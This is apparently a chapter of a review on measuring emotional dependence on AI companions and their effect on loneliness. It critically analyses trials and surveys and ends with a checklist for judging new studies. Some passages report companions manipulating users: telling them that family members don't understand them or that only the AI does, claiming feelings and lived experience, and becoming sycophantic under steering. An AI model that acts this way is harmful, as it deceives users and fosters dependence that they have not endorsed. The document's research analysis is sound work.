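One test comes from addiction research, in which psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually rise and fall together, but some gamblers and drug users pursue the habit harder while enjoying it less. The student who is bored by his companion and still can't close it fits this pattern. The test would not flag a user who adores her companion, even if she has dropped all her friends for it.

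A test of displacement would detect her dependence, because it measures what the companion crowds out. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. With open-ended topics, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%, while the preferences of people assigned to impersonal topics hardly changed. Shi and colleagues argue that people develop this reliance without intending to, for instance when a request for help with a tense email turns into a conversation about the colleague who provoked it.

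The researchers acknowledge that these are stated preferences, and someone who says she would rather tell an AI about her marriage may still call her sister about it. Some of the shift may also reflect sensible learning, if people had underestimated how useful such a conversation would be. To show that AI is displacing human contact, researchers would have to record whether participants confided in fewer people or spent less time with them. Even a reliable measure would be of little use for people who had nobody to see in the first place.

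Clinicians often ask whether someone has tried to cut down and failed. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China who used companions, asking about difficulty cutting down, distress without access, continued use despite harm, and putting the AI before communication with people. The question about cutting down relies on the person's own standard, since she decided to use the companion less, but it misses everyone who has never tried. Trouble stopping also isn't unique to companions, as one comparison found word games more habit-forming than Replika.

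The same questionnaire also counts feeling understood by the AI, and relying on it for emotional stability, as signs of problematic dependence. The better the AI met people's psychological needs, the higher they scored on dependence. Satisfaction could cause dependence, as the researchers suspect, but the questionnaire could also be partly measuring how well the companion works. The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* has a similar problem, because its items on emotional dependence include regarding the AI as an emotional companion, and most happily married people would say the same of their spouse. Evaluators should therefore read the items before accepting a dependence score, and give most weight to those about loss of control and damage to the rest of life.

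### Reliance that a user would endorse

Another approach is to judge a user's reliance by what she would think of it herself. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, which is fine. It is different if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should give that support while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of it. The document adds that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because he adds something to our lives and not because we feel compelled.

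This is a good standard, whether or not Claude meets it. It allows for a recluse who has thought about his life and likes it, but counts against the student, who would be ashamed of his nights if he added them up. It also allows for differences in how much company people want and from whom.

However, a companion can influence how a user reflects on her reliance. When the parents of one woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* did not support her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how precious that kind of fulfilment was to her. Other companions claimed that only they truly understood the user. Someone who has heard this for a year may sincerely endorse her reliance, partly because she now believes that nobody else would understand her. A user can also make the opposite mistake and disown a harmless habit because his brother laughed at it.

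Evaluators can reduce these problems by asking at the right times. Before starting, users can write down how much they want to use the companion and what they want it to change. A month later, away from the app, they can look at a record of what they did and say whether they are content with it. A user who planned on twenty minutes in the evening but averaged two hours may decide that the time was well spent, but she will make that judgment knowing how much she used the companion.

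### A trial with warmer and colder versions of one model

Kirk and colleagues designed their month-long trial to test whether relationship-seeking makes wanting and liking diverge. They used a technique called steering to vary how strongly the companions invited a bond while changing as little else as possible.

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers and calculates the next word from them. The researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply invited a relationship and the other avoided it, to train a single list of numbers for an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. Adding this list to the model's own numbers partway through the calculation made the inviting replies more likely. The full list made the model strongly relationship-seeking, and half of it made the model moderately so. Subtracting the list produced two more reserved versions, which made five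 versions including the unaltered model.

Written instructions are simpler than steering, but users can override them more easily. In simulated conversations where a user asked the model to act more like a tool, instructed models became about four points less relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that steering changed how warm and sociable the model seemed, with little loss of coherence.

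In spring 2025, the researchers running the main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions of the model. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy, the latter as a debate, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 completed the final session. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single session, so differences between those two groups are weaker evidence than differences between versions of the model.

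The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two reserved ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
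| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Every difference except the one for helpfulness was too large to put down to chance. The moderately relationship-seeking version scored highest for appeal, attachment and future demand, ahead of the strongest version. With drugs, by contrast, a larger dose tends to create more dependence. Kirk and colleagues think people may be put off when a machine displays lavish emotion or claims to have lived a life. They also placed other models on the same scale, where 0 is the unaltered model and 0.5 the moderate version. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already more than halfway to the style that people in the trial became most attached to.

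### Liking fell while sadness at parting rose

The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points to 4. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the reserved versions rose by 0.19, so slightly less than half of the narrowing came from growing boredom with the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest came from people warming to a model that didn't try to befriend them. A developer who wants to keep users for months might therefore lose less by making a model reserved than first impressions suggest. But the participants were paid to come back, and real users might have left before they learned to like the reserved model.

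Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, by contrast, rose by almost 2 points a week on average across all versions. It rose somewhat faster with more relationship-seeking models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

Excitement also fades while attachment grows in a good marriage, so this pattern alone is not alarming. It is more worrying because participants' sense of being connected and understood also fell, by 1.7 points a week, whereas couples who grow closer as the excitement fades usually feel better understood. The decline was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions.

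On the last day, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their model and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of the people who had a single session. Participants who said goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't. However, the rate was not clearly higher for the relationship-seeking versions than for the reserved ones. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, perhaps because they were curious how it would respond, and 16% of them felt worse about it afterwards.

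Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. They measured liking by participants' ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting by how sad participants felt when the week's conversations ended.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | about 45% | about 13% |
| **Liking fell** | about 23% | about 19% |

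For most people, wanting the model and liking it moved together. The researchers describe the 23% who wanted it more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency.

That description goes further than the measure supports. The sorting uses only the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point is in the same group as someone who became miserable. Sadness at parting is also a standard marker of attachment, and it is not the same as craving. The trial could not observe compulsive use either, because the researchers fixed how often people talked to the model. The 23% are better described as showing an early warning sign than as having become dependent.

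### One extra case for every 23 people

The trial can still show whether relationship-seeking makes this warning sign more common. The number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology, is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

*number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)*

Kirk and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.28, which means that the odds of showing the pattern were 1.28 times as high with the relationship-seeking versions as with the reserved ones. They also report a number needed to harm of 23, or about one additional person with the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a reserved one. Together, these figures imply that about 21% of people showed the pattern with the reserved versions and about 25.4% with the relationship-seeking ones, a difference of 4.4 percentage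 points.

Out of every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version, about six showed the pattern, and about five of those would have shown it with a reserved version as well. The "one in 23" figure is therefore the approximate share of users in whom the model's style caused the pattern, not the share who become dependent.

Calling the figure a number needed to harm assumes that the pattern is a harm, which is debatable for the reasons above. The figure also applies only to this comparison, in which everyone was talking to an AI, and to this level of background risk. If only 5% of another group showed the pattern with a reserved model, the same odds ratio would raise the share to 6.3%, and the number needed to harm would be 76. Among people who already lose control of their use easily, the number could be much smaller.

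The rise could also be due to chance. If the relationship-seeking style made no difference, a rise at least this large would occur in about one in 40 trials (*p* = 0.025). Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, not a decrease. That choice is defensible because they had predicted an increase, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the conventional cutoff for statistical significance. This implies a plausible range for the true rise from almost nothing to nearly 9 percentage points. The number needed to harm could be as low as 11, or there could be practically no extra cases.

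The number was 20 in an earlier version of the paper, so it is also somewhat sensitive to the details of the analysis. The estimate in that version was one extra case for every 12 people when they had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model, compared with political conversations with a reserved one. The first combination is closer to how people use companions, so the figure of 23 may understate the risk for companion users. Reliably detecting a rise from 21% to 25.4% would take nearly 1,500 people in each group, and this trial had roughly 800.

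### No gain in emotional or social health

Some extra sadness at parting might have been acceptable if the relationship-seeking versions had made people happier or less lonely. They did lift mood slightly more than the reserved versions during each conversation, by 2.9 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end, the two styles differed by 0.02 standard deviations in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being combined) and by 0.05 in social health (loneliness and social ties combined), and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

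The trial was large enough to show that even a small effect of 0.2 is unlikely in either direction. The plausible ranges are −0.10 to 0.06 for emotional health and −0.04 to 0.13 for social health. But the participants were a cross-section of British adults who talked for at most ten minutes a day. Many were hardly lonely, so the average could hide a benefit for the few who were very lonely.

The topic seems to have mattered slightly more than the style. People who discussed their feelings and personal lives for a month ended with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved by 0.16 standard deviations, while the emotional group had barely changed. Kirk and colleagues infer that emotional conversations took the place of something more useful rather than harming people. This is reasonable,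 but it relies on comparing two studies, and people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from those who sign up for one session.

### Warmth mixed with false claims

The trial's most important limit for judging an honest companion is that the steering changed several behaviours at once. Kirk and colleagues' definition of relationship-seeking included behaviours open to an honest companion, such as humour, a distinct personality and signs of interest in the user. It also included simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, which an honest companion would have to avoid. Stronger steering increased all of these together and also made the model more sycophantic. The trial therefore cannot show what a warm companion would do if it never claimed to have feelings or a past.

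The false claims may have caused much of the effect. People who used the relationship-seeking versions for a month rated AI as seeming 11 points more conscious than people who used the reserved ones did, and were about 5 points more inclined to believe it really is conscious. Someone who half believes the model will miss her has a reason to be sad at the end of the week, and an honest companion would remove that reason.

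Kind attention alone may also be enough to create attachment. People grow attached to those who listen to them, and appeal fell in the strongest version, where claims of feeling and experience should have been most blatant. If those claims put people off, removing them could make a companion easier to get attached to. These explanations can't be separated using this trial because all the ingredients varied together.

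A trial could separate the effects of warmth from those of claiming to have feelings by comparing four versions of a companion: warm or reserved, each with and without the claims. The researchers would check that all four flattered users little and to the same degree. If the false claims caused attachment and the warning sign, developers could remove the claims and keep the warmth. If the warmth caused them, a warm companion that made no false claims would carry the same risk, and its maker would need to show that users benefited from it.

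## Measuring effects on well-being in trials and long-term surveys

Researchers can study effects on well-being by running a trial, by following users for a long time, or by surveying many people once. Trials are the best way to find out what effects a companion has, but so far they have been short. Surveys cover people who chose to use a companion and may have used it for years, but it is much harder to tell from them what caused what.

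### What each design can show

A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so large enough groups start out roughly alike in loneliness, shyness, income and everything else, including things nobody measured. A difference between the groups at the end then comes from the companion or from chance.

This protection covers only what the researchers randomised. Suppose they give everyone the same chatbot and let people decide how long to talk to it. If those who talk for an hour a day end up lonelier than those who talk for five minutes, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or they may have talked for an hour because they were already lonely. This comparison has the same weakness as one from a survey, even though the data come from a trial.

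Random assignment fails to protect against bias if researchers leave out people who gave up on the companion. Careful researchers therefore use an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in their assigned group, including people who never opened the app.

In a panel survey, the same people answer the same questions several times, often over a year or more, so researchers can see what changed first. But the participants decide how much to use a companion, and their reasons may also affect how lonely they become. A cross-sectional survey, in which people answer only once, can show whether users are more or less lonely than non-users, but not why.

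Whatever its design, a study needs a comparison group to show that a chatbot reduced loneliness. Fortune (2026) reports that loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot in a New York pilot programme. To credit the chatbot, we would need to know how much loneliness changed among similar people who didn't use it.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT by text or voice

Shi and colleagues' figures on confiding in AI come from one of the largest trials so far, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people over four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and main results. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one. They also randomly assigned each person to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics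 or whatever they liked, which made nine conditions. People assigned personal or impersonal topics received a new prompt every day.

The researchers found no significant effect of the conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some effects of voice and topic, so articles that cite the trial for those effects are out of date.

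Each of the three modes had about 327 people. By the rule of thumb given earlier, comparing groups of that size can reliably reveal differences as small as √(16 ÷ 327), or 0.22 standard deviations. Each of the nine combinations had only about 109 people, which raises that minimum to 0.38. An engaging voice is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on loneliness over a month, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

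Shi and colleagues reported that participants' preferences shifted from confiding in people towards confiding in an AI, but by the end of the four weeks this shift had not led to a detectable difference in loneliness or in time spent with others.

Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. Newspapers are most likely to quote this finding, but it is a correlation. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more appealing as company, also tended to report more dependence and more problematic use. ChatGPT may have harmed the heavy users, but the researchers did not assign heavy use at random. Someone whose flatmate moved out in the second week, for example, would have had more free evenings for the chatbot and more reason to feel lonely. The correlations were also weak, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.06.

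By the end of the month, participants in the trial were, on average, slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether it contributed to either change.

### Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a group without AI. They randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Word games are a sensible comparison because they also involve typing alone on a phone and come with rewards and advertisements for a subscription. Participants sent timestamped screenshots to prove they had done their daily task, which they did on 6.6 days a week.

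At the end, the Replika group did not differ significantly from the word-game group in loneliness or in social health, measured on an 18-item scale about friendships, belonging and support. The two groups also gave similar ratings of how much the activity had helped or harmed their relationships.

The groups did differ temporarily in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Replika users averaged about 1.9 after one week and after two, compared with about 1.5 for the word-game players. The difference had disappeared by the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with other people. This could be a good sign if Replika made people more interested in company, but not if it left them wanting something it could not supply. However, the three questions don't mention other people, so a participant who was looking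 forward to the next chat with Replika could also have agreed with them.

Participants who saw Replika as more human-like thought it had affected their relationships more, and mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that chatbots influence people's social lives by seeming human, and that this may be cause for concern. But the study did not randomise how human Replika seemed, and people who enjoyed the chats may have answered both sets of questions favourably. Those who saw it as more human-like scored no better or worse on the scale of social health. Their belief that Replika had helped their relationships is therefore not good evidence that it had.

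Four weeks after the trial, 130 participants reported whether they had kept using Replika or playing word games. In the Replika group, 14 of 65 (22%) had used it again, and 6 (9%) were still using it. In the word-game group, 40 of 65 (62%) had played again, and 26 (40%) were still playing. This is evidence against the idea that nearly everyone who tries a companion becomes dependent on it. It is much weaker evidence about the few who do, because the trial recruited people willing to do either task for money, not people looking for a companion. People can also keep using something without being dependent on it.

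The analysis covered the 155 people who finished, 78 in one group and 77 in the other. Groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. A companion that reduced or increased loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations would usually have produced the same null result.

### Six weeks with an app designed for well-being

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, ran a trial of Flourish, the app that let every simulated user leave in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks it over with them and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting somebody. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either the app or a waiting list. They asked the app group to use it at least twice a week for six weeks, and included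 everyone in the analysis regardless of how much they used it.

Compared with the students who waited, those with the app improved more, or declined less, on six of twelve measures: positive mood, loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad scale of flourishing. They did no better on negative mood, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in their studies, and the result for closeness to their college was uncertain.

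The benefits were small. At week six, positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher in the app group. But the gap between the groups was 1.09 points at the end and had grown by only about 0.66 points during the trial, which suggests that the app group started slightly ahead. Allowing for that, the effect on mood is closer to 0.2 standard deviations. All six significant results had *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant if we divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of measures, a strict correction for testing so many. Still, chance alone would rarely produce six such results out of twelve, all favouring the app, although the measures overlap and so the results aren't independent. A small real advantage over the waiting list seems likely.

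The cause of the advantage is less clear. The students knew whether they had received the "science-based well-being app" or were on the waiting list, and Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that hope and attention can improve answers to a questionnaire. If the app itself helped, the chatbot may have contributed less than the walks and compliments. Loneliness also fell among the students on the waiting list, presumably because they were making friends during their autumn term. Without that group for comparison, the whole decline among app users would have looked like an effect of the app.

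There are some reasons for caution. The paper reports that students used the app 3.5 days a week, but its own fortnightly averages come to about 2.6, and only 43% met the minimum of two days a week throughout. Just over a quarter of students did not complete the final survey, with similar losses in both groups. Cachia and Zhao work for the company and sit on its board. De Freitas, a co-author who also led the audit of farewells, advises the company and holds shares in it. The team did register its hypotheses in advance, publish the data, and leave recruitment and data collection to colleagues with no stake in the company. Having outsiders repeat both the trial and the audit would still be worthwhile.

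### How repeated surveys deal with reverse causation

None of these trials lasted more than six weeks. For longer periods we depend mainly on surveys, where the biggest problem is reverse causation, because loneliness may lead people to use AI companions rather than result from using them.

Suppose researchers find in January that people who use companions more are lonelier. They can question the same people again in May and fit two equations:

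*loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × use in January + other factors*

*use in May = c × use in January + d × loneliness in January + other factors*

The number *b* measures whether heavier users in January were lonelier in May than lighter users who had been equally lonely in January. *d* measures whether lonelier people later used companions more than less lonely people who had started with equal use. If loneliness drives use and use does not affect loneliness, *d* should be positive and *b* should be zero. A single survey cannot separate the effect of use on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on use.

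This works only if the January scores are accurate. Suppose Ruth and Dana both rate their isolation as 5 out of 7 in January. Ruth is usually a 6 but has had a good week, and Dana is usually a 4 but has had a bad one. Ruth talks to a companion every night, as lonelier people tend to, and Dana doesn't. In May their ratings return to 6 and 4. The companion has had no effect, but *b* comes out positive because Ruth seems to have become lonelier and Dana less lonely.

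When researchers survey the same people three or more times, they can compare each person with herself. They can check whether a user was lonelier than she usually is after a period of using the companion more than she usually does. Anything that stays the same throughout, such as her temperament or the remote village she lives in, does not affect the comparison.

Comparing people with themselves over time does not remove the effects of circumstances that change. If Ruth's best friend moves abroad in February, she may talk to the companion more in the spring and feel lonelier by the summer, as the friends' phone calls become rarer. The extra use would come before the extra loneliness without causing it. Researchers can ask about events like this and adjust for them, but they will miss those they didn't think to ask about.

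The gap between surveys also matters. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) surveyed 753 Finnish adults six times and compared each person's answers over time. People were lonelier than usual when their internet use was more problematic than usual, but neither problem predicted the other after six or twelve months. Any influence may come and go within weeks, in which case surveys half a year apart will not show which came first. The same could be true of AI companion use and loneliness.

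### A year of chatbot use in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year to look for influence in both directions between chatbot companionship and loneliness. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered all four times. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes in the previous four months.

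People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose use had increased also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. On this evidence, loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other.

The evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier depends on the measure. Greater use predicted more emotional isolation when Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people with less connection still turned to chatbots more, but greater use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. The claim that lonely people seek out chatbots therefore has better support than the claim that chatbots make them lonelier.

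The difference has at least two possible explanations. A single question is noisier, and noise can create a false effect, as it did for Ruth and Dana. Or chatbots may leave people feeling more isolated without changing how connected they are overall. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Folk and Dunn's suggestion that easy conversations with AI crowd out better ones with people, because that should eventually reduce connection.

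Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up or having a child. Social connection tended to fall after a break-up, but people did not use chatbots more after any of these events, so such events are less likely to explain the results. The list would still miss gradual problems, such as a long quarrel with a sister. The study also counted people as social users if they had asked a chatbot for advice on a life decision, so its questions covered more than companionship. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

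### A year on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people who had already chosen to use the companion app Character.AI. They asked how intensively people used it, whether they used it for company and how much they confided in it, then asked them again roughly a year later.

None of the three directly predicted well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and current use. The links they did find were indirect. People who used the app heavily at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and heavy users at that time had lower well-being.

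Zhang and colleagues then estimated how much of this could be due to seeing less of other people. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Those who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying these gives a tiny effect of roughly 0.02 standard deviations.

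Lower in-person contact accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the link between use and well-being, although the paper's abstract says it "mainly explained" the link. After the researchers adjusted for contact, a difference in well-being of 0.06 remained for intensity of use, compared with the 0.02 explained by contact. The remaining 0.06 was no longer statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it is zero.

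The order of events is also unclear, because the researchers measured in-person contact, through which app use supposedly affects well-being, only once. A user may have become depressed, stopped going out and then started using the app.

Most of the people who missed the second survey had left the recruitment website, which on its own is unlikely to bias the results much. But people with lower well-being and less intensive users were more likely to return, so the researchers lost many of the happy and heavy users whose experience could have contradicted the findings. They applied a statistical correction, which can help with differences they measured but not reliably with those they didn't.

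### When users are less lonely but dependent users are lonelier

A survey of older people in Guangzhou shows how easily two results can seem to conflict. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) questioned 427 people aged 60 or over. Of these, 168 had recently used AI for company, reassurance or sharing their feelings, and most of the 168 used Doubao, a Chinese general-purpose assistant.

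Among people with an average number of friends and relatives, users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users in similar circumstances on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. The gap was 1.6 points among people with fewer contacts and 0.7 among people with more. But among users, loneliness was 0.75 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence.

Both can be true because they compare different people. The average user scored 2.7 for dependence. If loneliness rises by 0.75 points with each point of dependence, a user would have to score a little over 4 to be about as lonely as a similar non-user. This calculation is rough because it combines two separate analyses, but it shows how a companion's maker and its critics could each quote a correct figure from the same survey.

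Neither figure shows what effect the AI had. Sociable people may be more willing to try a new app, and users in this survey were better educated and more confident with smartphones than non-users. About a quarter of users had another person help them use the app, which is itself a form of company. One of the three questions about loneliness asked how often people lacked companionship, and some users may have counted Doubao as company.

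Reverse causation is just as plausible for dependence, since a lonely person will probably be more upset when the app is down than someone with plenty of company. The four questions on dependence were also new, and two of them asked about relying on AI to calm down or manage emotions, which distressed people need to do more often. Chen and colleagues do not claim that AI use relieved loneliness or that dependence increased it.

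### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between trials arises because they compared different things. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a trial in which 296 new students spent two weeks either chatting with a supportive AI friend, writing one sentence a day in a journal, or texting another student.

| Trial | Length | Use per week | Comparator without a human partner | Difference in loneliness |
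|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | At least 35 minutes | Other versions of ChatGPT | None detected |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | About 70 minutes | Word games | None detected |
| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | 5 to 20 minutes | Waiting list | Small advantage for the app |
| UBC News | 2 weeks | Daily chats | One-sentence journal | None detected |

Flourish has shown an advantage only over a waiting list. The chatbots tested against a game, a journal or another chatbot did not detectably reduce loneliness. Perhaps any pleasant daily routine helps a little, and the chatbot adds nothing. But Flourish differs from those products, so we can't assume that it would also do no better than a journal.

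The amount of use varies almost as much. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, people who talked to AI socially averaged about five and a half hours a week, nearly five times the minimum in the Replika trial and more than nine times the minimum in the ChatGPT trial. A companion could be harmless at ten minutes a day but displace a good deal of human contact at an hour, and none of these trials would have revealed it. Researchers could hardly assign people to several hours a day if they suspected harm, but they could ask heavy users to cut down and randomly choose who does so first.

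Another difference between the products is that Sunnie encourages users to contact other people, for example to thank a friend, whereas Replika offers itself as a friend. Cachia and colleagues suspect that this encouragement contributed to the gains in belonging. They could test this by giving some students a version of Sunnie that talks in the same way but never suggests contacting anyone.

Results may also depend on who takes part. People in the Replika trial mostly seemed to have little wish for company, averaging under 2 on a five-point scale, and a companion can't do much for someone who isn't looking for one. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial among 120 college students with severe loneliness, in which those who used Replika became less lonely. They also followed a detailed plan that included regularly telling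 the chatbot how they felt, so either their loneliness or the plan could explain the better result. The survey in Guangzhou likewise found the largest gap among people with few contacts. However, Cachia and colleagues found no clear sign that Flourish's benefits depended on students' initial mental health, and Guingrich and Graziano found no larger effects among their more vulnerable participants, of whom only 31 had used Replika.

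Finally, people can feel cared for in a conversation and stay lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* sorted 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI mainly as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. Users with closer bonds felt much more cared for and much closer to someone, but loneliness barely differed between the groups. Researchers will therefore report a much larger benefit if they ask users whether they feel cared for than if they ask about loneliness. Zhang, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, calls AI companionship a "social snack", appealing in the short term but not nourishing. To test that comparison, researchers would have to question the same users minutes after a chat and again months later.

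### A checklist for a new study

Suppose a company announces that its companion cut loneliness by 20% among 600 users in eight weeks. These questions would help a reader decide how much to make of it:

1. **What did the other group do?** If there was no other group, or only a waiting list, we still don't know whether the companion beats a journal.
2. **Did chance decide who used it?** If users chose the companion, or if the headline compares heavy users with light ones, the study is a survey even if the company calls it a trial.
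3. **How many people started?** A result from 600 out of 650 is much safer than one from 600 out of 2,000, because the missing 1,400 may have left disappointed.
4. **When did the researchers ask, and about what?** Look for answers given on an ordinary day, not just after a chat, and for a record of time spent with people.
5. **How large is the effect in standard deviations?** Percentages depend on where a scale starts. A fall from 5 to 4 on a scale from 3 to 9 is 20%, but if we number the same scale from 0 to 6, it is a fall from 2 to 1, or 50%.
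6. **What range of effects fits the data?** "No significant difference" may only mean that the study was too small.
7. **Did the researchers name their main outcome in advance?** If they measured twelve things and announced one, ask about the other eleven.
8. **For a survey over time, how often did they measure each thing?** If a claim says that use reduces contact and less contact then reduces well-being, they need to have measured all three at least twice, and preferably three times.
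9. **Who took part, how much did they use it, and which version?** Ten minutes a day among contented students tells us little about a lonely man who talks to a newer model every night.
10. **Who ran the study, and can others check the data?** A company's involvement does not make a result false, but a result is more convincing when people with nothing to sell have repeated it.

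## Comparing a companion with a human partner

People who use a companion may do better than people on a waiting list and still benefit less than they would from talking to a friend, or even a stranger. Philosophers who defend an honest companion think it could do some people more good than other people do, so testing their claim requires a comparison group who talk to a person. Two experiments with such a group had results that seem to conflict. In the first, fifteen minutes with a chatbot eased loneliness about as much as the same time with a stranger. In the second, students who texted a stranger for two weeks became less lonely, but those who texted a chatbot did not.

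### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

In the first experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. A fifth group talked to the same chatbot but believed it was a person. The companion was an early version of Jessie, which De Freitas also used in his experiment on farewells. Participants rated statements such as "I feel left out" on a 100-point scale before and after the session.

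| Activity | People in the analysis | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and his co-authors conclude that the companion worked as well as another person and better than YouTube, but their groups were too small to establish either point. By the sample-size rule, an experiment with about 50 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.57 standard deviations. The published averages and test results imply that the companion could have been anywhere from 6 points better than the stranger to 7 points worse, and the total relief from either was only 7 points. The companion's 3.7-point lead over YouTube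 could also be due to chance.

Assignment to a human partner was only partly random. If the software could not find someone a partner within a minute, it moved them to the group with the disguised chatbot. The analysis also leaves out 374 of the 601 recruits. Of these, 305 had wrongly answered a confusing question about what the study had asked them, and including them did not change the main results. Most of the other 69 had realized that the disguised chatbot was not a person.

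The team's later, much larger experiments leave little doubt that a caring chatbot can briefly ease loneliness. In one of them, 1,381 people talked for 15 minutes to one of three GPT-4 chatbots. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie, the caring chatbot, and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional response. It did not change detectably with a bot that could only do sums, convert units and correct grammar.

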